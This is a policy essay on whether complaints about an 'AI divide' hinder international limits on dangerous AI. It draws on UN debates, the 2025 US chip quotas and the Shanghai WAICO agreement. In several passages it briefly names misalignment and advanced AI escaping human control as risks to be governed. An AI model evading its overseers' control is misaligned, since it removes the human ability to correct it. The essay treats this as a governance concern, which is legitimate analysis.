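# Whether the AI-divide framing obstructs international limits on dangerous AI capabilities

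## What is in dispute: the AI divide, limits on dangerous AI, and benefit-sharing

The AI divide is the gap between countries in access to AI computing power, models, skills and gains. Diplomats also use the phrase to argue that this gap is unjust. China and many developing countries argue this at the United Nations, and some of them describe controls on chips and powerful AI models as discrimination. Scientists, AI companies and some governments have called for international limits on the most dangerous AI. People disagree about whether talk of a divide makes it harder to agree on such limits, and whether China and developing countries would accept limits that came with a share of the benefits.

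All sides of the dispute spoke at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected these proposals. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, quote him as saying worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", and that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, attacked exclusive "small circles" that force countries to pick sides. According to 界面新闻's *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said such circles harm the development of smaller states and serve a few great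 powers' wish to monopolise technology, and that AI should not become a game for "rich countries and rich people".

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, stated the same worry as a condition: "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) without stopping it. Amodei had called for it earlier that month (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

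In this exchange, the American government turned down international controls, and Kratsios did not complain of any divide. Fu and Dar spoke of exclusion, but neither refused limits. Fu wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Dar went further and told the council that humans must keep control over the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). Speeches are weak evidence of what a government would sign.

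### The AI divide in figures

The physical part of the gap is the easiest to measure. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* reports that in June 2025 high-income countries held 77 percent of the world's capacity in colocation data centres, which rent out space and power to many customers. Upper-middle-income countries held 18 percent, lower-middle-income countries 5 percent, and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent. Supercomputing capacity was even more concentrated. High-income countries had 97 percent of the combined capacity of the world's top 500 machines. Middle-income countries other than China and India, which produce about 15 percent of world output, had 1 percent.

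Use of AI products is spread more evenly. More than 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to a web summary of the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). That share is partly due to their much larger population. The World Bank found that internet users in middle-income countries averaged fewer than 0.4 visits a month to tools such as ChatGPT, compared with nearly three in rich countries.

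The hardware figures matter more than the traffic figures for the question of limits, because a limit on dangerous AI would apply to large training runs and the strongest models, not to ordinary chatbot use. Most developing countries have neither, so they would give up the option of having them later. Chinese writers emphasise this point. A report from Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, warns that late developers used to catch up through industrialisation and technology transfer, and that AI may leave them less time to do so. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, summarises the argument as a slide from "developmental lag to structural dependency".

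The political claim covers more than hardware. 虎嗅网's *从人工智能“时代之问”，到29国签署协定* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, uses World Bank figures to describe four gaps: in access to networks and computing power, in the ability to adapt models locally, in influence over the rules, and in who keeps the gains. On influence over the rules, The Global Observatory's *When It Comes to Responsible and Safe AI* (2024) reports a count of more than 470 sets of AI rules and principles from 2011 to 2024, of which Europe, the United States and China produced 63 percent and African countries 2 percent.

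China speaks about the AI divide both as the second-ranked AI power and on behalf of countries with almost no AI development of their own. It counts itself part of the Global South, a loose political label for developing countries, and was still a middle-income country by the World Bank's 2025 figures. Yet it filed 66 percent of the world's generative-AI patents between 2014 and 2023, and Chatham House, a London policy institute, places China and the United States far ahead of all other countries in developing AI.

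### The limits at issue, and the dangers

A *compute cap* is an agreed limit on the computation used to train a model, or on the computing power that a country or company may hold. Compute is computing power, measured in chips or total operations. Which countries a cap restricts depends on its design. A limit on the size of any one training run would restrict the United States and China now but would not affect Bangladesh for years. A limit on each country's stock of chips, if based on present holdings, would fix today's ranking of countries in law.

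A *nonproliferation bargain* is a deal in which some states forgo a dangerous capability in return for benefits and promises from those that have it, as in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An *access limit* is a rule or company decision that keeps a capable model from some users or countries. It needs neither a treaty nor the consent of those it excludes. An *export control* is a national law that forbids the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or requires a license for it. It also doesn't need the consent of the countries it restricts, and when it rations chips by country, it works as a compute cap on them.

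Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, listed the main dangers of AI for the Security Council in September 2025. According to the United Nations transcript, *Open debate of the Security Council*, they were the concentration of power in a few companies, countries or individuals; malicious use, such as help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks; and misalignment, which at its extreme means that humans lose control of advanced AI. Different limits address different dangers. Access limits address malicious use but do little about a developer that loses control of its own model. Compute caps bear most directly on loss of control, because they slow the growth of the systems that might escape human control. Any limit that locks in the present leaders makes the concentration of power worse. The complaint about gatekeeping is therefore also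 a safety concern, whatever the motives of the people who voice it.

Benefit-sharing means giving other countries AI services, computing power, money or technology, with or without conditions. When the benefits depend on the recipient's restraint, they are an incentive to accept limits. Kratsios did not ask for restraint in his offer to allies and partners, so the offer could not be used to secure limits.

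### Discrimination and containment

These debates mix two accusations. The *discrimination charge* is that a restriction presented as safety or security in fact keeps some countries behind. The narrower *containment charge* is that the restriction is meant to hold back China. Fu Cong made the discrimination charge again on 24 November 2026, when he asked the Security Council, in the words of Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security, erecting technological barriers". Liao Fan, who directs an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes both charges in one newspaper commentary. ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) summarises his objections that rich countries take data from poor ones and deny them a fair share of the gains, and that "small yards and high fences" around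 chips and foundation models amount to geopolitical containment.

The charges of discrimination and containment call for different remedies. Cheap computing power for Bangladesh or DR Congo would partly answer the charge of discrimination, but only a change in how the restriction treats China could answer the charge of containment. Developing countries can also accuse Beijing of discrimination. Dar said that decisions on AI's risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals", and a private settlement between Washington and Beijing would fit that description. His remark is limited evidence of Pakistan's independence, though, because the country is a founding member of China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dar praised in the same speech.

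### How the framing might obstruct a limit

Most governments cannot test for themselves whether a frontier model would help someone make a pathogen, so they judge the motives of whoever brings the warning. A leading country would propose much the same restriction whether it feared the danger or only wanted to keep its lead, so other governments can learn little about its motives from the proposal alone. A government that has heard for years that restrictions are discrimination will lean towards suspecting that safety is a cover, and will give evidence about the danger less weight than it should. Such a government disputes the danger, or the good faith of the proposer, and shows little interest in amending the terms. Nigeria came nearest to this in September 2026, when its vice president told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." But a government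 can reach the same refusal without any talk of a divide. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, was just as hostile to early regulation, on the ground that it gives some people power over what everyone else may create.

Developing countries often negotiate at the UN through the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 states that issues joint statements with China. These statements need wording that every member can sign. If that wording treats restrictions as discrimination, a member that would accept a compute cap has to contradict the group publicly to say so, and the most reluctant members in effect decide for the rest. The September speeches that Jahangir and Hendrix collected do not seem to show this pressure to conform. Pakistan took calls for pacing seriously, India insisted on each nation's right to develop its own models, and Barbados wanted rules that every state had had a chance to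 shape. This is only mildly reassuring, because a country can easily differ from the group in its own speech, and the pressure comes when the group has to agree on a text.

The AI-divide framing could lead poorer countries to demand more before they accept limits on dangerous AI. If the gap is an injustice, they are owed the money and technology to close it, and countries do not normally make concessions in exchange for what they are already owed. Their requests are already considerable. Bangladesh wants technology transfer, skills development and affordable access, while DR Congo backs a capacity-building fund and ties AI infrastructure to its cobalt. Such demands would obstruct an agreement only if they exceeded what the leading countries were willing to provide, and the present evidence does not show how much that is.

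### Explanations that do without the framing

The simplest alternative explanation is that the United States does not want limits. In September 2025 its delegation rejected what it called "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that the delegation had taken a different tone in the council less than a year before. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets Kratsios's remarks to the council as a resolve to minimise the role of international bodies altogether. Chatham House attributes this position to self-interest, since a country that hosts many of the largest AI companies, and can regulate them at home whenever it likes, gains nothing from a treaty. If this is right, complaints about discrimination have done little to obstruct limits, because the United States did not want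 them anyway.

A second difficulty is verification, or checking that parties keep an agreement. Bengio told the council that agreements must be verifiable because countries may not trust each other, and that the hardware and software for this were still being developed. Chatham House holds that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If talks failed for this reason, the cause would be disagreement over inspection, regardless of how the parties described the divide.

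Alternatively, China might refuse any limit while it is behind, however it justified the refusal. A country that is behind has reason to refuse limits that lock in the ranking, but also reason to support limits that hold the leader back while others catch up. So China's support for UN governance does not show that it would bind itself. CSIS interprets that support as a way to weaken American leadership and gain influence while Washington withdraws, and Beijing risks little by offering it as long as it expects an American veto. Nobody has tested whether China would agree to a limit that the United States had already accepted.

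According to Chatham House, many developing countries depend on technology from the United States or China and put access to it ahead of regulation. These interests would make their governments wary of limits even without the AI-divide framing.

### The framing as an opening bid

The opposite hypothesis is that the complaint supplies the terms of a bargain. Dar's sentence about gatekeeping reads naturally as a condition for accepting pacing. Liao talks of monopolies and containment but also asks for UN-centred regulation, shared security protocols and help for poorer countries to build capacity. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025) gives the official version, in which every country has the right to develop AI, with "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits". A negotiator could work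 with demands like these. They are fairly close to Bengio's own goals for governance, which include worldwide sharing of benefits alongside safe development.

A sincere condition and a polite refusal sound alike until someone meets the condition. Telling them apart requires looking at cases in which something was at stake: four episodes in AI policy since 2024, three older treaties whose opponents made the same charge, and a set of draft AI agreements that offer benefits in exchange for restraint. The same questions apply to each.

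1. Was a limit really on offer? Finland and Norway launched an appeal for control of frontier models in September 2026, and it asks for testing before release and for governments to explore an international institution. A government can decline to join without having refused a limit.
2. Who refused it, and for what stated reason? Stated reasons can mislead, but a refusal by Washington over sovereignty and a refusal by Beijing over inspection point away from the framing.
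3. Did the charge of discrimination change the outcome? This is the hardest to answer, since the countries that make the charge are mostly countries with an interest in refusing anyway. The best evidence comes where states with similar interests spoke differently and also acted differently, or where the drafters took out the unequal feature and the objectors then signed.
4. Did offered benefits change it? Here the timing and the conditions matter. A country that signs after a firm offer of money or technology, and had held out before it, has shown that its complaint had a price. If it takes the benefits and still refuses, it was probably objecting to the limit itself, or to something that the money did not touch.

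## The United States' 2025 country quotas on AI chips

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) capped the AI computing power that most other countries could buy. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. No government has come closer to putting a compute cap on developing countries. The countries under the cap had no say in it, though, and the United States set no limit on computing power at home. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The case is therefore good evidence of how governments and companies react to a cap, but it reveals little about how a cap works.

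### Who could buy what

The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Companies from eighteen allies and partners (Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve European states) could buy the chips without a license if they certified that they would not pass them on. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, stayed under the near-total ban that already covered them. The embargo list, which the law firm Perkins Coie reproduces, also contains some of the world's poorest countries, including Afghanistan, Haiti, Somalia, Sudan and DR Congo.

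About 120 countries fell in between, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Each had a quota of 790 million points of "total processing performance" for the three years through the end of 2027. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference for AI chips at the time, scores about 15,800. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* gives the quota as 49,901 H100s, at a cost of roughly $1.25 billion. Every country in this middle group had the same quota, including India, with more than 1.4 billion people, and Iceland, with fewer than 400,000.

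A single buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and these did not count toward its country's quota. Less advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count either, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out. A government that gave Washington security assurances could double its country's quota.

The largest exemption was for companies. A firm from the middle group could apply to become a "validated end user", with its own allowance outside the national quota. The allowance started at about 40,000 H100s per company in each country in early 2025 and rose to about 320,000 in 2027. To qualify, the firm had to meet American security standards, open its records to inspection and remove advanced Chinese chips from its supply chain, and its government needed an arrangement with the United States. The Carnegie Endowment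 (2025), a Washington think tank, saw this as an incentive for foreign firms to adopt US standards. Large cloud companies from the allied countries could also build in the middle group, but could put no more than 7 percent of their computing power in any one of its countries.

The rule also required a license to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By default, the bureau would refuse licenses to companies based outside the allied countries. Models with published weights were exempt, as was any closed model weaker than the best published one, since there would be little reason to steal a model worse than one available for free. Validated companies could not train a model above the threshold in a middle-group country, or rent chips anywhere to a middle-group customer to train one. The rule placed no new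 restrictions on using the strongest models over the internet.

### What India could have bought

India is a useful example because it was likely to need more chips than its quota allowed. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) expected it to reach the ceiling quickly (*The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*). The table compares India's possible purchases under the rule with single data centres in the United States. The figures for India use conversions by CSIS, and those for the data centres use estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. An H100 equivalent is the peak computing power of one H100 chip.

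| Computing power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| India, basic quota to the end of 2027 | about 50,000 |
| India, quota doubled by a deal with Washington | about 100,000 |
| One validated Indian company, end of 2027 | about 320,000 |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee, September 2024 | 100,000 |
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 200,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon site, New Carlisle, June 2025 | 300,000 |
| Planned site, Shackelford County, Texas, late 2028 | 4,200,000 |

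Four months before the rule came out, one American data centre had twice as much computing power as the basic quota allowed all of India for three years. With a doubled quota and one validated company, India could have reached about 420,000 H100s by the end of 2027. A second validated company would have had its own allowance of 320,000. India could therefore have far exceeded the basic quota, but only with the US government's approval.

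If India had put its basic quota of 50,000 H100s in one cluster and run them at a third of their peak speed, it would have reached the rule's threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ operations, in about ten weeks. India would have fallen behind because its quota was fixed while the frontier advanced. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

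For most of the 120 countries, the quota was too high to matter. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy observe that most data centres contain far fewer than 50,000 AI chips. Bangladesh would have had to spend over a billion dollars on chips to reach its quota.

### The official reasons, and the complaints

The bureau worried mainly about leakage. It cited Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions, and it warned that anyone who stole a model's weights could copy them and send them anywhere at once. It also feared misuse of the models for weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It hoped that slower diffusion would leave time to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters spread around the world. Safety advocates make a similar argument for pacing.

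But in the same document, the bureau also argued that national security requires the United States to keep its technological lead in AI, citing the export-control statute. It set the allowances for validated companies about twelve months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. That delay gives both safety researchers and American companies an extra year, so the Indian government cannot tell from the size of the quota which of the two the bureau cared about more.

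The loudest complaints came from friends of the United States. India and Israel objected to their exclusion from the favoured group, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. CSIS expected resentment in Poland and the Baltic states, NATO members that had firmly supported US security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. It thought Malaysia would lose most, because the country was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre capacity by 2026. The American company Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, published a series of blog posts against the rule. Nvidia, the main seller of the chips, also opposed it. A few governments in the Middle East and Central Asia gained, because buyers there had previously needed a license for every purchase and the rule gave them a quota and an exemption for small orders.

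China had little to lose directly, since it was already under the ban, but it could lose its supply through third countries. The rule also gave it a diplomatic opening. An analysis in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, discusses the quotas alongside the AI capacity-building plan that China's foreign ministry had announced a few months earlier, which offered to help developing countries build infrastructure and models. According to the article, few governments were likely to accept the offer at once, because Chinese chips were worse and in short supply, and working visibly with Beijing could hurt a country's standing with Washington. The article predicted that more governments would turn to China as its chips improved.

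### How far the rule earned the charge of discrimination

The rule did discriminate, in that it sorted countries by name and treated them differently whatever they did. To be in the favoured group, a country needed measures against diversion, which any government could in principle adopt. It also needed an environment in which companies would use AI to advance the common security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its allies, which is a test of political alignment with the United States. No developing country was in the group. The rule allowed for deals that would double a country's quota, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that it mentioned no way for a country to move into the favoured group. They recommended adding one, partly to counter the impression that Washington meant to exclude the Global South permanently.

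Defenders of the quotas argued that few of the countries concerned had ever been serious contenders in AI. CSIS objected that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try."

Other features of the rule fit the charge poorly. It did not sort countries by wealth, and it put Switzerland, Singapore, Israel and Portugal under the same ceiling as Yemen. It did not restrict open-weight models or online access, so it had little effect on the use of AI, and its ceiling was far above what most poor countries were going to buy. India, Malaysia, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all middle powers with large plans for AI, had the strongest complaint.

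According to CSIS, the quotas were partly meant to leave fewer spare chips that might end up in China. Developing countries that had no quarrel with the United States thus lost some of their freedom to buy chips because of its dispute with China. This makes it hard to separate the charge that the quotas were meant to contain China from the charge that they discriminated against developing countries. It also makes Beijing's talk of "small circles" persuasive to governments that have no special sympathy for China.

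On balance the charge seems to me about half right, if "half" can be given a meaning.

The design of the quotas justified the complaint about status, because countries had no way to qualify for the favoured group, but much less of the complaint about development, because few poor countries would have come near the limit.

### Withdrawal, and the policy that followed

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports the bureau's view that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and harmed diplomatic relations. The sanctions-research company Kharon quotes the bureau as saying that the rule had hurt relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The American government therefore gave a version of the discrimination charge as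 a reason for dropping the quotas, but it is doubtful how much the charge contributed to the decision. Nvidia and Oracle wanted the rule gone, and the new administration wanted to sell American technology abroad. India and Israel were the governments whose complaints it had most reason to listen to, and neither was objecting on behalf of poor countries.

Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that the bureau issued alongside the announcement. They covered the use of advanced chips to train AI models, the diversion of chips, and advanced Chinese chips. The last document warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world. Washington had removed a ceiling on American chips for developing countries and, in the same week, warned them against the main Chinese alternative. In August 2026, after the quota policy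 had ended, CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US trade regulations, still showed the rule's instructions for countries "subject to a per-country TPP allocation."

Policy towards China then loosened. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level. It attached conditions meant to keep China's advanced computing capacity below that of the United States. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so those orders came to about forty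 times the quota that the Biden administration had planned for India. Not all of the orders may be delivered, but their size is hard to reconcile with the argument that security required the quotas.

Congress, by contrast, was moving toward tighter export controls. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export-control bills, and the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places, was also making its way through the legislature. Location verification would help enforce export controls and help inspectors check a negotiated compute cap. The United States tightened its chip restrictions again just before the Shenzhen summit of November 2026.

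### Whether export controls help or hurt a later agreement

Critics argue that controls presented as safety measures erode the trust that a real safety agreement would need. CSIS argued that governments had tolerated American controls while these targeted China, but would now see that Washington could turn the same controls on them. It expected middle-group countries to build modest AI systems of their own and rely on open-weight models, for which China is the leading supplier, rather than openly revolt. If that is right, the controls would also leave Washington with leverage over fewer countries. The Diplomat's article adds that existing models can already be misused, so keeping other countries a generation behind does not remove the danger, and that countries competing for dominance will not cooperate to reduce it.

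The quotas could plausibly have reduced trust, but the effect is hard to find in what governments later did. Pakistan was in the middle group, yet its foreign minister was open to pacing in September 2026. India's insistence on developing its own models fits the critics' account, but India had reason to insist on this even without a quota.

Defenders answer that controls create bargaining power, because a country that wants chips will accept conditions to get them. The rule applied this idea through its doubled quotas and validated companies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy favour using chips as leverage but warn that Washington cannot run dozens of such negotiations at once. The Biden administration took months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirati government.

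The other defence is that controls buy time. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on national security, called computing power America's most defensible advantage and wanted to keep cap-like limits on countries able to overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A country that is well ahead can also slow down for safety without losing its lead. How much time the controls buy is disputed. The Diplomat's article notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a competitive model on just over 2,000 chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling has undermined enforcement and that a policy centred on hardware no longer suits AI.

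Neither side of the argument about leverage dwells on what the leverage was for. Under the Framework, Washington asked foreign companies to secure their data centres, respect human rights and cut ties with Chinese suppliers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest asking the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI, and India to lower trade barriers and buy American oil and gas. None of these is a commitment to limit dangerous AI that the United States would also make. In May 2025 Washington gave up the quotas without asking for anything in return, and seven months later it set a price in money for access to the H200. It could have offered chips in exchange for restraint on either occasion but did not, so the quotas cannot show whether China or India would have accepted such a deal.

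## United Nations talks and the World AI Cooperation Organization, 2024–2026

One government set the chip quotas that limited what other countries could buy, but China and developing countries choose which texts they accept at the United Nations. Between March 2024 and August 2025 they accepted three General Assembly resolutions on AI. In July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese project based in Shanghai. None of these texts limits dangerous AI, but diplomats tend to reuse phrases that everyone has already accepted, and a phrase such as "non-discriminatory" could make a limit harder to negotiate later.

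### Three resolutions and a vote

General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, which helps explain why governments agreed on them so easily. The United States led the first, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024, with China among its more than 120 co-sponsors. Cai and Guan (2026) point out in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, that the resolution ties AI governance to sustainable development, the digital divide and capacity-building in developing countries. It also calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law, which is the closest any of the three resolutions comes to a prohibition. But it covers only civilian AI, and each government judges whether its own systems comply.

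China led the second resolution, on capacity-building, which the Assembly adopted in July 2024. President Xi Jinping has since listed it among China's contributions to AI governance and stressed that it passed by consensus (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). The United States supported it, although the text asks for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI and American controls on chip sales to China were already in force. Six months after the resolution passed, the Biden administration issued the chip quotas, so it evidently did not think the phrase committed it to anything. If so, non-discrimination language in a resolution is a weak obstacle to restrictions when a government wants to impose them, though it may matter more when a government needs a reason to refuse one.

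The third resolution, of 26 August 2025, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members assess evidence on AI's opportunities and risks but may not prescribe policy. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its mandate, which is to discuss cooperation, share best practices and help with development goals and "closing the digital divides between and within countries." The mandate does not include negotiating limits on AI capabilities.

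The Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote as well. It did vote in February 2026, when it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The support of China and most developing countries for the panel matters because governments that cannot test frontier models themselves would find it harder to dismiss a warning from an Assembly-appointed panel as an American company's marketing or a plan to hold others back. The panel has published only one report so far, and no government has had to act on it.

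### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reported in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* that it drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The co-chairs' summary returns several times to AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation. Such a summary records what the co-chairs heard, and states do not sign it.

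Limits on frontier AI did come up. According to the United Nations transcript, Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired one of the sessions, recalled that Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. Dario Amodei made a similar request to the Security Council two months later. But Guterres does not represent a state and cannot formally propose a treaty.

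In its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries based in Geneva, calls on governments to back their existing commitments with financing and measurable progress. Its complaint that richer governments have not funded their promises is fair. But it could also slow a bargain over limits on dangerous AI capabilities, because a government that has waited years for promised money will want to receive it before signing anything new.

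That summer, executives of the leading AI companies sat with the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, at Évian, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The G7 is a smaller and more powerful group of governments than the one that met in Geneva. Developing countries think the real decisions are made at meetings like Évian rather than in Geneva, where they get to speak.

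### What became of the call for red lines

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that every state agrees to forbid, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Over 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state signed, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project. The signatories wanted governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026.

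No such agreement exists, and no government seems to have proposed binding text for one. Magliveras (2026), who teaches international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the UN's work on AI in August 2026. He concluded that it could not lead to binding regulation and that nobody there was discussing a treaty. Ressa spoke at the Geneva Dialogue, but the Dialogue has no power to draft a treaty.

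The United States made the clearest objection, which was to international authority over AI as such. Its delegation rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council two days after Ressa's announcement, and President Trump rejected global rules again in November 2026.

Developing countries should not, however, be credited with supporting red lines that Washington then blocked. India had an obvious opportunity to propose them in February 2026, when it hosted the fourth global AI summit, the first in a developing country. The Delhi declaration "did not include any concrete commitments", according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, and it promoted voluntary projects such as pooling research capabilities. The United States had refused to sign even the previous year's statement, so it would probably not have signed one with red lines.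 India may have preferred a weak declaration with more signatures, and it may not have wanted red lines either. No developing country is known to have called the red lines discriminatory, but none had a draft to accept or refuse.

### What the Shanghai agreement contains

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A proposal published on the German international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog recommends a treaty body, modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could harmonize safety standards, monitor compliance, help with technology transfer and keep AI capabilities from concentrating dangerously. The organization might have become such a body, which could oversee a bargain in which states accept limits in return for technology.

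The agreement of 16 July 2026 creates something much looser. Magliveras goes through it article by article. Article 2 gives the organization four purposes:

- developing and applying AI that is centred on people and available to all;
- expanding cooperation and creating "an open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development;
- bridging the AI divide by making AI technologies and services more accessible;
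- addressing AI's risks together and promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI.

Article 3 restricts the organization to civilian AI. The functions it lists include matching suppliers with buyers among the members, building skills, aligning development strategies and technical standards, and jointly building an open-source ecosystem. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, adds that the organization is to respect national sovereignty. Magliveras mentions no clause on compute, testing before release, inspection or export controls.

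This wording accommodates some limits better than others. A ceiling on the size of any single training run, the same for every country, would fit all four purposes, and its supporters could cite the fourth. Kenya could reasonably object that a cap based on present chip holdings would not be the non-discriminatory environment it had agreed to. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would conflict with the promise of a joint open-source ecosystem. That promise matters a lot to members that cannot afford American subscriptions, since Chinese companies give away the weights of strong models.

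Even on open weights, China's position is less rigid than it sounds. On 24 July 2026, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include China and the United States, issued a statement at a meeting China hosted in Chengdu. The *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) encourages support for open-source models whose developers use strong safeguards. Governments could build on that language to bar the release of models that fail a safety test. However, the statement is voluntary and does not define strong safeguards.

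The sovereignty clause need not block inspection, because a state can agree to inspectors as an exercise of its sovereignty, and many have done so under arms treaties. The clause would matter if a majority tried to impose inspection on a member, which is conceivable under the voting rules. The Council, in which every member has a seat, decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the membership. With the original 29 members, the quorum is 20 and 14 votes would be enough. (Magliveras gives 13, but two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14.) Magliveras thinks the organization could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, though nobody has tested this. China has no veto, but the other members seem unlikely to outvote it, since it proposed the organization and hosts it.

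A member can leave by giving one year's notice and paying what it owes. Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, so a country can receive the organization's benefits without promising any restraint in return. This makes the benefits harder to use as an incentive.

The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (10 November 2026) reports that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to approve it.

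### Xi's speech, and what China offered

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after the signing. He said AI must always remain under human control, and he called for early warning and emergency response systems and for measures "to forestall loss of control." Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, calls this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She doubts that it shows concern about misalignment as safety researchers understand it. She notes that the party's theory journal had just published an essay with a much wider idea of human control, which included preserving human judgment and power.

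Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, nevertheless sees a change. She says Chinese officials regarded the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and talk about it more now that the models are approaching the frontier. She also thinks China has more reason to show foreign audiences, such as the signatories of the red lines call, that it shares their worries. Lu leaves open whether anything will come of this. If she is right about the cause, China's willingness to discuss limits depends on how close its models are to those of the United States, and complaints about the AI divide have little influence on it.

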